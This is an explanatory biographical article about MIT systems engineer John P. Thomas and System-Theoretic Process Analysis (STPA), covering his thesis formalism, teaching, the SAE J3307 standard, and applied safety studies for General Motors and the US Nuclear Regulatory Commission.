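# John P. Thomas: MIT systems engineer and co-developer of STPA

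## Career, posts at MIT and the STAMP workshops

John P. Thomas is a systems engineer in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on system safety and developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor who supervised his doctorate. STPA is a method for finding, before an accident, how a system could cause harm, and it applies Leveson's theory of accidents.

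Sources differ slightly on Thomas's current post, but Co-Director of MIT's Engineering Systems Laboratory is the better supported title. He uses it himself in the most recent dated source, Thomas and Young (2026), *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a talk of 25 March 2026. The talk also lists him as Executive Director of the Partnership for Systems Approaches to Safety and Security (PSASS), the MIT body that develops and spreads these methods. *We Guide You Home* (2023), from the US air traffic controllers' union NATCA, also introduced him as Co-Director when he gave a keynote at the union's conference. Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Primer and Mini-Tutorial*, used "Director". His undated MIT staff page, *Dr. John P. Thomas*, calls him Director of the laboratory's Safety and Cybersecurity Group, but a list further down the page calls him director of the whole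 laboratory. He may well run the safety group as well as co-directing the laboratory.

### Accidents with no broken part

Much of safety engineering developed around component failures. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. Thomas grants that such methods serve their purpose, but he criticizes their handling of software in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), a report published by Sandia National Laboratories. Software does not wear out, but it can do the wrong thing because someone programmed it to. Thomas wrote that, in practice, analysts often leave software out of the tree or put it in a box marked "software failure" without analyzing it further.

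His standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction* that every part worked. The legs deployed during the descent, as planned. The footpad sensors picked up the vibration, which was within specification, and sent a momentary signal to the computer, as required. The computer then shut down the descent engines, as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 50 miles an hour.

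Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident like this as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to the thing it controls and gets feedback from it. The controller uses that feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the thing's state, and chooses commands based on that model. The lander's computer received a false sign of touchdown, so its process model showed the craft already on the ground. The same analysis works when a part does break, so STAMP includes component failure as one cause among others.

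STPA turns this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as death or damage to a vehicle, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surroundings, will lead to a loss.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. One of Thomas's examples is a computer that shifts a car into Park while the car is moving.
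4. Build loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe command could come about (a faulty speed reading, say) or how a safe command could go out and have no effect.

A companion method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), applies the same model to an accident that has already happened.

### From industry to Leveson's group

According to MIT, Thomas held engineering positions in aerospace, automotive, defence, telecommunications and other sectors, then returned to university because he had begun to recognise patterns in the troubles of large complex systems. His 2026 slides list 26 years of experience in engineering and in operating complex systems, which would put the start of his career at about 2000. Neither his doctoral thesis nor his MIT biography states his earlier degrees. The degrees from Santa Barbara and Georgia Tech listed in the University of Colorado's *John E. Thomas*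 belong to a different engineer, who works on resilience.

At MIT he joined the Engineering Systems Division, an interdepartmental unit. Leveson invited him into her research group in his first semester, and Thomas writes in his doctoral thesis (2013) that without the invitation "none of this would have been possible". His committee came from several fields, with Leveson from aeronautics, Joseph Sussman from civil engineering and John Carroll from organisation studies. He received the doctorate in June 2013 for work that gave STPA a formal structure. MIT's libraries catalogue the thesis, which has the same title as the Sandia report, under the name John P. Thomas IV.

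MIT lists his later posts, in order, as research assistant, postdoctoral associate, instructor and research scientist, followed by the directorships. Few of these posts are dated, and none is a professorship. By 2016 he was supervising students. He and Leveson advised Dajiang Suo, one of the newcomers thanked in the 2013 acknowledgements, on *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA* (2016). Bill Young, also thanked in those acknowledgements, later created a version of STPA for security and was Thomas's co-speaker in March 2026. Thomas also sits on committees that write safety standards for aircraft and cars.

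Which organisations employed him, and which only worked with him, is harder to settle than it should be. Under "Past industry experience", his MIT page names these twelve:

- companies: Google, Ford, General Motors and Raytheon
- civil agencies: NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- research bodies: the Electric Power Research Institute, Sandia and Lincoln Laboratory
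- armed services: the US Air Force and the US Army

Thomas and Young list eleven of the twelve organisations, all except Raytheon, under "Industry Advisor", and add Meta, the US Navy, the US Space Force, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Northrop Grumman. So Thomas has advised most of the well-known organisations, and may also have been employed by some of them. Raytheon is the most likely former employer, though no source confirms this outright. The distinction between advising and employment is not always clear. Sandia, for example, published his 2012 report while he was a doctoral student, but the title page gives his affiliation as MIT. He also gave a lecture to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 2018, *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*.

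### Teaching

His main course at MIT is System Safety (16.863), which runs from September to November. He has also taught subjects including software engineering, human-centred design, control theory and discrete mathematics.

MIT OpenCourseWare has published lecture notes from an earlier run of System Safety, in spring 2016, as *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*. The notes name no author, so Thomas may not have written them. Students work through a proposed procedure for flights over the North Atlantic, in which pilots would be told the distance to nearby aircraft and could ask air traffic control for permission to pass. The loss is a collision, and the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation. One unsafe control action is carrying out the manoeuvre after the controller has refused it, or when the conditions for it do not hold. Students then turn each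 unsafe action into a design constraint, such as requiring the pilot to start the manoeuvre within a set number of minutes after rechecking the conditions. The notes number only two steps and treat the hazards and the diagram as preliminaries. The four-step version came into use later.

Outside MIT, Thomas founded the STAMP Institute, which sells online classes to professionals. The institute describes itself as independent of MIT, although its main course, *System Safety and STPA*, adapts his MIT materials. The course has about 40 hours of videos, reading and exercises, with a fast track of about 16 hours. The sales page compares it with a seat in the MIT class, which is listed at $11,940. In a note to prospective students on the institute's site, Thomas says that he usually teaches companies and regulators, and that individuals had been asking for something cheaper and more flexible.

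Thomas has a commercial interest in STPA. He helped define the framework under which engineers become certified in it, he sells training in it, and in 2026 he and Young advised that high-consequence projects should require certified practitioners. That advice may be sound, since many engineering methods go wrong when untrained people use them. But because of his commercial interest, his reports of STPA's success need outside confirmation more than a disinterested researcher's would.

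### PSASS and the STAMP workshops

PSASS draws on several MIT schools, other universities, companies and government agencies, and its affiliates work in fields from spacecraft to oil and gas. It runs sponsored research, places graduate students in industry and offers short classes. It also aims to give companies, regulators, unions and customers a place to cooperate without legal trouble or conflicts of interest. Its best known activity is the MIT STAMP Workshop, where users of STPA and CAST present their work.

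The first STAMP workshop took place on 17–19 April 2012, to mark the publication of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. MIT News reported more than 200 registrants from 19 countries beforehand and more than 250 attendees afterwards, from fields including missile defence, road tunnels and medicine. The 2014 workshop drew about 240 people from 20 countries, with aviation the largest group and cars second, according to Leveson's *STAMP news and conferences* (2014). The 2020 workshop moved online because of COVID-19, as a first-time attendee noted in Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020). MIT now charges nothing and lets anyone register.

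Thomas regularly teaches newcomers at the STAMP workshops. His *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) was the opening lesson that year, and he gave a longer version in 2024. In the 2024 version, he is frank about the limits of a tutorial, using a slide to compare the session, which lasts under five and a half hours, with real training, which takes about 40. According to the slide, the tutorial ends at a set time, 10:30, whereas people complete the training by showing that they can analyse a real system and meet 25 certification criteria.

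Thomas relies heavily on accidents to persuade his audience, both in these lessons and in similar ones he gives elsewhere. In his 2020 tutorial for the flight-test community, he describes a Learjet 60 whose tyre exploded during its take-off run in South Carolina in September 2008, damaging the sensors on the landing gear. The computer's process model then wrongly indicated that the aircraft was in flight, so the computer ignored the pilots' command for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. The crash destroyed the aircraft. Parts did break in this accident, unlike on the Mars lander, but Thomas focuses on the control system, which in his words "operated exactly as designed".

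The same tutorial applies the idea to a human controller. On Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a sea wall on landing, the pilot flying had moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle had entered a mode in which it would not add thrust by itself. He called for both flight directors (the cockpit guidance displays) to be switched off, which would have let the autothrottle add thrust again. His colleague answered "okay", but one stayed on. When the pilot raised the nose at low speed, he expected thrust to increase. In this analysis, the unsafe control action is the nose-up command, explained by the pilot's false belief about thrust, which nothing in the cockpit corrected. Thomas warns on the slide that he is oversimplifying a complex accident.

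Thomas also uses the workshops to try out changes to the method. In 2016 he presented a new process for building loss scenarios, with a nuclear example. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) described the process as having been in testing for eight years.

According to MIT's *2024 STAMP Workshop Program (Virtual)* (2024), Thomas opened the meeting of 23–26 September 2024 with Leveson and gave a talk on helicopter controls with an engineer from Bell Flight. Other speakers came from Boeing, Google, Qualcomm, Network Rail and a New York cancer hospital. Most of them liked the method, since people seldom present a tool they have given up on. But a Czech team reported that three departments of a civil aviation authority had tried audit questions based on STAMP, and that the one responsible for technical audits remained unconvinced.

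The 2025 workshop was again online and free, on 22, 25, 29 and 30 September. MIT's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025) lists Thomas for the welcome with Leveson, a talk on aviation regulators' trial of STPA, a CAST study of a helicopter's certification with two co-authors, and a talk with Richard Bondi of Google. Bondi and Thomas discussed a 2024 attack in which someone planted a backdoor in Unix software by manipulating its maintainers. They drew the stages of the deception as control loops to show where outside pressure could push a volunteer into an unsafe decision. Other speakers applied the methods to Britain's high-value payment system and to nearly 100 incidents involving AI.

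The next meeting came only six months later, with sessions on at least 23, 25 and 26 March 2026. The talk with Young was on the 25th. On the 26th, *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) dealt with driverless cars at city junctions when the infrastructure fails.

On the 23rd Thomas ran a practice session with two Google employees, and Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, show how he now teaches the fourth step. The controller is an engineer who keeps an online service running. The unsafe control action is that the engineer does not roll the service back to its previous version while the current one is harming customers. Participants then had to fill in four classes of scenario:

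| Where the trouble lies | What happens | One possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The engineer has correct information and still does not roll back | Doubts that the rollback will work |
| Feedback | The information does not show the harm | Monitoring covers only part of the service |
| Path of the command | The engineer orders the rollback but the service never receives it | A freeze blocks all changes |
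| Controlled process | The service receives the order but does not carry it out | The old version needs a database that no longer exists |

The session ended with a claim from Google's own use of STPA. In 26 hours of engineers' time, STPA found seven critical flaws in a design that reviewers had already approved for release, and the team credits this with preventing a major regional outage. Thomas and colleagues do not compare the result with a second review of the same design by another method, so it does not show that only STPA could have found the flaws.

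## The doctoral thesis, the STPA Handbook and the industry standard

By 2013 engineers had tried STPA on spacecraft, missile defence and railways, and Thomas was convinced that it worked. But in his doctoral thesis he complained that people applied it "ad-hoc", with no rigorous procedure or formal structure. An analyst looking for unsafe commands had four headings (withheld, given, mistimed, wrong duration) and had to think of examples for each, with no rule for when to stop.

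The results could also be too vague for engineers to use. One of Thomas's examples is a space station's robotic arm that captures a vehicle "too early", which leaves unclear what has to happen first. He rewrites it as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, which an engineer can design against.

### The four parts of an unsafe command

Thomas defines an unsafe control action (the thesis says "hazardous") as a four-tuple, (SC, T, CA, Co):

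- SC is the source controller, the person or machine that can give the command.
- T is the type, either Provided or Not Provided.
- CA is the control action, meaning the command itself.
- Co is the context in which the controller gives or withholds it.

Suppose a train's door controller opens the doors while the train is moving. SC is the door controller, T is Provided, CA is the open command and Co is "train is moving".

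The control structure already lists the controllers and their commands, so the main work is defining the context. Thomas splits it into variables (V), such as train motion, and values (VL), such as stopped or moving. A variable paired with a value makes a condition, Cd = (V, VL), and a context combines conditions on different variables. The tuple counts as an unsafe control action only if it can cause a hazard H from the list drawn up at the start.

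The variables also come from that list. If one hazard is doors opening on a moving train, the controller has to know whether the train is moving. Speed is continuous, but the analysis needs only two values, zero and nonzero.

Although T has only two values, the analysis still covers timing and duration. Thomas gives "too early" and "too late" their own columns and treats an order to stop doing something as a separate command. This approach uncovered unsafe commands that went on for too long, which early STPA studies had not looked for, and STPA gained a category for them in 2011, before he finished the thesis.

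Once the variables and their values are defined, a computer can list every combination. If n variables have k₁, k₂, … kₙ values, there are k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ contexts, and the analyst considers both giving and withholding the command in each. Engineers then cross out the harmless combinations, which Thomas calls "a trimming exercise". This is much easier than trying to think of every hazardous combination from scratch.

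### Opening a train door

The thesis uses the automatic train door as a recurring example. The three hazards are that the doors close on a person (H-1), the doors open while the train is moving or not in a station (H-2), and people cannot get out in an emergency (H-3). For the open command, Thomas uses four variables with two values each, which makes 16 contexts. Often one or two variables are enough to determine whether giving or withholding the command is hazardous, so the 16 contexts reduce to six rows. The table here merges two of his, one for giving the command and one for withholding it.

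| Train | Emergency | At platform | Person in doorway | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Either | Yes | No, by assumption |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Only if late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No | No |

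Each "yes" under opening becomes a rule that the controller must not open the doors in that situation, such as while the train is moving. Each "yes" under not opening becomes a rule that the controller must open them, such as when the train has stopped in an emergency.

The last row, an ordinary stop at a platform, has no "yes". Keeping the doors closed there would cause none of the three hazards, so the train's purpose has to determine what the doors should do. With that purpose included, the table reduces to one requirement: the software must give the open command if and only if the train is stopped and either there is an emergency or the train is at a platform. The "only if late" entry adds a time limit for emergencies.

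In the 2012 Sandia report, Thomas admits that an example this simple is fairly obvious and probably does not need a formal method. The example is useful because a program can follow the same steps for a system where the answer is not obvious.

### Generating requirements and finding conflicts

The program needs four true-or-false functions. HP is true if giving a command in some context causes a hazard, and HNP is true if withholding it does. FP is true if the system needs the command to achieve one of its ordinary functions, F. R is the answer the program has to find, and it is true wherever the software must give the command. Thomas then sets three rules, which hold for every hazard, function, controller, command and context:

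- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)
- FP(F, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

A command must never be given when it is hazardous, and must always be given when safety or function requires it. A software tool that applies the procedure produced the door's safety requirements in SpecTRM-RL, a formal language that engineers can read as a table.

Sometimes no R can satisfy the rules. If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, the controller causes a hazard whatever it does. If HP and FP are both true, the system cannot perform its function safely. The program can find both kinds of conflict by searching the tables, before anyone writes the system's software.

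The door table nearly has such a conflict. If there is a fire on a moving train, passengers could fall out if the doors open and may be trapped if they stay shut. Thomas's solution is to change the train so that passengers can walk to the next car while the train brakes. The "by assumption" in the table depends on that change.

A more serious case in the thesis concerns a nuclear plant valve that can shut off steam from a steam generator. The variables are a ruptured tube in the generator, a leak in the feedwater pipe, a leak in the steam line, and whether the backup cooling is adequate. Of the 16 contexts, the seven with a rupture or leak and inadequate backup cooling are hazardous whether or not the operator closes the valve. Nuclear engineers and regulators told Thomas, in effect, that earlier safety analyses of the valve might never have considered these contexts.

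For the study, he assumed that the valve should stay open if only the tube has ruptured and close in the other six cases. Existing controllers ignore the state of the backup cooling and may close the valve after any rupture. He was right to ask for experts to review his assumptions, because the table raised a good question but didn't show which choice would do less harm.

### What still needs human judgement

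Thomas is clear that engineers still have to decide which combinations are hazardous, resolve the conflicts, and work out why an unsafe command might occur. They have to judge the hazards themselves because there is usually no complete model of the system early in a project.

The choice of variables seems the weakest point. Thomas describes the generated list as a superset of the real unsafe control actions, but that is true only if the analyst has named every variable and value that matters. If nobody lists "partly open" as a state of the door, combining the listed values will not produce it. The tables therefore make the search complete only relative to the inputs, which is still useful. Thomas says that the approach is not infallible and depends on the user for these inputs.

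The table's size is another problem, since each new two-valued variable doubles the number of rows. Thomas proposes analysing broad variables such as "emergency" first, then having software substitute the readings of individual smoke, fire and gas sensors. He also lets engineers write a few rules that fill in hundreds of rows.

The evidence that all this improves results comes from worked cases. *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* lists a radiation therapy machine, adaptive cruise control, a passing procedure for oceanic flights and a Japanese cargo spacecraft. In his thesis, Thomas credits the approach with finding safety requirements that normal development had missed. But elsewhere he calls the search for causes in one of the air traffic studies he cites for this ad hoc, so some of the credit may belong to STPA in general rather than to the new procedure.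 A fair test would compare teams analyzing the same system with and without the tables, but the thesis does not include one.

Thomas later looked at a different kind of automation. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), he gave the chatbot the STPA Handbook, asked it to analyse a generic satellite, and asked for corrections where the results needed them. He had heard of teams already using ChatGPT this way on safety-critical systems but could find no careful study of the practice. Because someone reviewed the output, he was testing ChatGPT and a reviewer together, and a result from mid-2024 would be weak evidence about current models.

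### Leveson's part and Thomas's part

Leveson created STAMP and the original STPA, including the idea of searching a control loop for unsafe commands and their causes. The thesis treats all of this as existing work. Leveson still makes the theoretical case alone in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), which argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

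Thomas added the four-part definition, the tables of contexts, and the rules for generating requirements and detecting conflicts. MIT also credits him with the formal structure behind unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Blandine Antoine, a fellow doctoral student, helped by trying some of the ideas on the laboratory's largest project, and Francisco Luiz De Lemos, a Brazilian nuclear engineer, supplied the expertise for the valve study. Thomas describes himself as "co-developer of STPA", which is fair for the procedure that people use today but would be misleading for the theory.

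### The Handbook and the new scenario step

Most engineers who learn STPA will never see the four-tuple and are more likely to read the *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote for people starting on a real project. Its forerunner, *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), already had exercises and answers to common questions. The Handbook is free for non-commercial use and deliberately leaves out academic references. It has a long tutorial on the basic method, followed by chapters on workplace safety, organisations, warning signs of rising risk, and introducing STPA to a large company. Engineers from Ford, General Motors, Boeing, Embraer and the US Air Force commented on drafts.

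Readers can follow its examples without an engineering background. A car ferry service in Washington state once came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. Nothing had broken, but the cars would not start and tow trucks had to clear the boats.

In his 2024 introductory tutorial, Thomas teaches a simpler version of the formal work, in ordinary English. Each unsafe control action has five parts: controller, type, command, context, and a link to the hazard. The first four parts correspond to the four-tuple, and the fifth to the hazard rule.

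In the Handbook's first chapter, Leveson writes that in all of the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found and many more, at much lower cost. For some of these comparisons, a footnote refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. That is weak support for a claim about all the comparisons, because presenters there tend to favor STPA.

Scenario building remained loosely defined for longer than any other part of STPA. Older teaching used a diagram of a control loop labelled with possible faults, such as a delayed sensor or a flawed algorithm, and people tended to tick off the faults one by one. JASA's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由*, a Japanese note on the change of terms, reports that Leveson said in 2015 that the phrase "hazard causal factors" had been a mistake because it encouraged checklists. The Handbook uses "loss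 scenarios" instead.

A new word doesn't tell a beginner what to write down, however. The thesis had already derived basic scenarios from the tables, such as "door open command provided but door does not open", and the method Thomas introduced in 2024 builds on the same idea. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that he wanted to help new practitioners who get stuck, to give scenarios a fixed form like that of unsafe control actions, and to let reviewers find gaps. Every unsafe control action now leads to the four classes of scenario in the Google exercise described earlier. For doors that open on a moving train, they would be:

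- The controller knows that the train is moving and gives the open command anyway.
- The train is moving, but the feedback tells the controller that it has stopped.
- The controller gives no open command, but the door mechanism receives one.
- The door mechanism receives no open command, and the doors open anyway.

The analyst then asks why each might happen. A reviewer can see at once if a class is missing, which was hard with a page of free-form scenarios. Finding every reason within a class still depends on the analyst's knowledge and imagination, much as choosing the variables did in the thesis.

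### From advice to a standard

Other organisations had begun to include STPA in their documents. ICAO (2024), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reproduces figures by Leveson and Thomas in its guidance on STPA. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists uses in automotive safety, aircraft cybersecurity, defence and nuclear control systems.

STPA became a standard most directly through SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022), numbered J3187, gave the car industry advice on how to do STPA. A revision the next year, J3187A, extended the advice to safety-critical systems in any industry. On 25 March 2025 SAE released J3307, a 42-page document that sets out what an analysis must contain before a team can claim to have done STPA.

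Mark Vernacchia, formerly of General Motors, chaired the task force. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on J3307 over five years. For each part of the four steps, the standard gives objectives, activities and deliverables, and the team must document the deliverables. It also covers management support, facilitators and a written implementation plan. A government or a manufacturer can therefore require STPA in a contract and check whether the supplier has complied. *Learnings from Creation of J3307* (Vernacchia, 2025) includes "never giving up even when it seems you're moving backwards" among its lessons, so the approval process was evidently difficult.

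Thomas probably helped write J3307, but no source names him as an author. MIT says he belongs to the committee responsible for J3187A, which the task force rewrote during the same five-year effort. But his MIT page mentions J3307 only in a list of standards in his technical background, and his 2026 slides credit the task force without saying whether he was on it. His influence is easier to establish, because J3307 tells practitioners to keep up with improvements to STPA, and Vernacchia gives Thomas's 2024 scenario step as an example of one.

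MIT also lists him on the committees for ARP4761A, on safety assessment of civil aircraft, and ISO 26262, on the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Inclusion in either standard would matter much more for a safety method, because so much of both industries follows them. But his committee membership does not show whether STPA is in either standard or which passages he wrote.

J3307 lets a customer check the analysis, but a team could produce every document the standard requires and still reason badly. Thomas helped to design a certification that addresses this risk by providing evidence that the analyst can do an analysis.

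### The 2026 audit

A year after the release, Thomas and Young described using J3307 to find out why a project had gone wrong. A government had paid for a multi-year effort to apply STPA to an information system whose failure would have grave consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what the government expected. The government had to decide whether to proceed, change course or pause.

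Thomas and Young reviewed the project's documents, interviewed the team and the people around it, and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed):

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team used the vocabulary of STPA but had not addressed 57 of the 68 applicable items, or 84%. Thomas and Young blamed the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and an implementation plan. They also pointed out that the project began before the standard existed.

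They say the standard helped answer people who might otherwise have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". This deserves scepticism, because if successes count in favour of STPA and failures count only against its users, nothing could count against STPA itself.

I would not press that objection too far in this case.

Thomas and Young measured the project against a published list that a much larger group had written. Most of the zeros mean that the team had not done the listed item at all, so the project provides little evidence of what people find when they carry out STPA.

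It may be better evidence of how hard STPA is to carry out. Capable engineers spent years on the project and mostly failed to do the analysis. That difficulty is a drawback for a sponsor choosing between methods, even if STPA works well when experts use it.

The audit also does not show that following J3307 would have saved the project. The auditors knew the project was in trouble when they scored it, and they report no J3307 scores for a successful one. They compare it with a successful US Air Force study of an aircraft flown by AI, which had training and a facilitator and took one or two weeks, but Thomas co-wrote the account of that study. The audit gives only totals, so it is unclear how many of the zeros were for missing analysis and how many were for missing plans and management support.

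The recommended remedies include training and facilitation, both of which Thomas provides. The better test would be for people with no stake in STPA to score how well a number of projects carried it out, before the results are known, and then see which projects missed serious hazards. If projects with high scores missed as many as those with low scores, the misses could no longer be blamed on poor execution.

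## Projects in cars, nuclear power and health care

Thomas has done most of his applied work for clients, including a car maker, a nuclear regulator and US health agencies. He carried out the analysis for some and taught the staff of others to do it. These real systems were a harder test of STPA than the train door example, but few of the projects checked whether another method would have worked as well.

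### Automated parking at General Motors

In 2016 Thomas, MIT graduate student Megan France and four General Motors engineers analysed automated parking for the company. One of the engineers, Mark Vernacchia, later chaired the J3307 task force. According to MIT, Thomas developed the study's model of the human controller from his doctoral work, and France evaluated it on the parking system.

STPA had until then used the same generic model for a driver and a computer. An analyst could write that the driver's process model was wrong and leave it there. The extended model asks what exactly the driver believes and how the belief arose. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, use the example of a driver who does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver could be wrong about:

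- the state of the system, thinking that it is on when it is off
- its behaviour, thinking that it will brake by itself
- the surroundings, thinking that nothing is in the way, or seeing the obstacle without realising that the car is heading for it

If the system switches itself off, the driver may think it is still parking the car, either because they didn't notice the change or because they noticed it but didn't understand it. Engineers need to know which, because a louder chime might help a driver who missed the change but would do little for one who heard the chime and didn't know what it meant.

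A driver can also be right about all three and still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to react. An engineer would miss these cases by assuming that anyone who sees the danger will brake.

The team then counted the unsafe control actions in four versions of the system, each with more automation than the last.

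| Version | What the computer does | Unsafe driver actions | Unsafe computer actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Also shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | Also detects obstacles and responds to them | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The most automated version had about 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent than the least automated one. Nearly all of the increase came from the computer, which had more commands that could go wrong. The number of unsafe driver actions barely changed, but the actions themselves did. Between Level 2b and Level 3, for example, six disappeared and 12 new ones were added.

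This is a good argument against assuming that automation makes the driver irrelevant to safety. But the count gives a rare, minor error the same weight as a common, deadly one, so it does not show that the most automated version is 50% more dangerous. Some unsafe actions may also be much easier to prevent through design than others.

France developed the method further in her master's thesis, as a way to compare designs and get human factors specialists and other engineers to talk to each other. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024), by researchers elsewhere, describes the method as placing the human at the top of the control structure. That arrangement suits a driver who supervises the automation but is a less obvious choice when driver and computer share control of the car.

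In two SAE papers from 2015, Thomas and his co-authors used the formal definition of an unsafe control action to find cases where several controllers in one car could interfere with each other. In 2016 he and three co-authors applied STPA, combined with software verification, to the controller of BMW's Active Cruise Control.

### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, have found digital systems increasingly difficult to evaluate because the parts depend on each other in many ways. In 2012 Thomas, Francisco Luiz de Lemos and Leveson studied the safety of digital controls for the NRC. The steam valve analysis in Thomas's thesis probably came from this project, since Lemos supplied the nuclear expertise for both. If so, the project's main result was the seven conflicts over whether to close the valve.

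Thomas briefed the Commission on accidents in which nothing breaks, which he said make up a growing share of all accidents. He told the commissioners that most software-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. His nuclear example was the controller for a pump that sends water into a reactor in an emergency. Steam drives the pump's turbine, and the controller adjusts a valve to keep the turbine at the right speed.

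Thomas described an event in which the pump system malfunctioned without any component failing. Steam could start to flow as soon as the admission valve began to open, but the controller got its enabling signal only when the valve was 17% open. The turbine appears to have sped up too much before then.

In what he called a blind test, STPA "identified the problem". The analysis listed 14 possible causes of the unsafe command. One was an enabling signal that arrives late because a switch has the wrong setting, which seems to match the event. The others included failed sensors and corrupted signals. The list is useful because a designer can work through 14 causes, but it does not single out the actual fault. Thomas gave no result for another method on the same controller.

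#### Training the regulator's staff

The NRC then paid for a larger investigation of whether its own staff could learn STPA, because companies were starting to use the method and the agency needed to be able to review their work independently. Thomas was the principal investigator. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes six seminars, four workshops and a forum on how STPA relates to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are. About 60 people took part, from summer hires to staff with more than 20 years of experience.

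The workshops used two real systems from the nuclear industry. The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of two to eight and did not tell them that professional teams had overlooked flaws in both systems. Groups could ask an expert facilitator about the method. After the groups handed in their results, the organisers compared them with what had gone wrong in operation.

Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results. Attendance mattered more than professional background. Some of the best performers were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, although the *STPA Handbook* warns that people with long experience of older methods may find STPA hardest to learn. All respondents to the final survey said they had understood the seminars.

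The participants' ignorance of the flaws is a strength of this design. But the organisers chose the systems because older methods had missed something in them, so those methods could not have come out well. No comparable group analysed the same systems using a fault tree. Some of the groups' success may therefore have come from having new people examine the systems, or from having a facilitator in the room.

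Thomas acknowledges other limits. Only staff who could find the time took part. The sessions were an introduction, much shorter than the 80-hour course he compares them with, and did not produce skilled practitioners.

Reactor designers often guard against software faults by using different kinds of equipment, so that one fault cannot disable everything. The NRC participants, who wrote their own section of the report, worried that a company might leave out this diversity and argue that STPA had already found every significant hazard.

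The participants did not think the NRC was ready to judge such a claim. It had no guidance for reviewing one, no criteria for deciding who was competent to do the analysis, and lacked "a good understanding of the variables affecting the quality" of an STPA. Even after a good analysis, the company would still have to prove that the finished system met the resulting requirements, and the participants believed current verification practice would not be enough for that. The staff liked STPA but would not have accepted it as a substitute for diversity, which I find more informative than the survey scores.

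A parallel project covered CAST, the companion method for analysing accidents. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, 2021) lists a seminar series, two workshops and two briefings for NRC leaders. Groups of two to five people analysed two real events and then compared their findings with the official investigations. The official results lacked most of the groups' findings, including mistaken engineering assumptions and reasons for operators' behaviour.

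All the participants thought the NRC would benefit from CAST. But about a third could not attend every session, and Thomas concluded that the agency would have to invest more before it could use the method. He reports no independent check that the additional causes were correct.

#### What the NRC did next

The NRC did act on one staff recommendation, to try STPA on something closer to a real application. *STPA Adoption Hurdles* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting case study, which NRC staff carried out in 2023. An interdisciplinary team with a facilitator analysed a digital reactor protection system, using documents from a reactor design that its developer had withdrawn. Another team learned the basics at its own pace and watched.

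The project ran on weekly meetings for five months, and the staff concluded that a short, intensive effort would have worked better. A bigger problem was that the documents, though numerous, lacked key information, especially about what the plant's operators were supposed to do and why. Without that information, the team could not properly include human actions in the control structure.

Companies do not currently supply this kind of information early in a licensing review. The NRC had taken up the training and the trial, but as of June 2024 its staff had not worked out what an applicant using STPA would need to submit.

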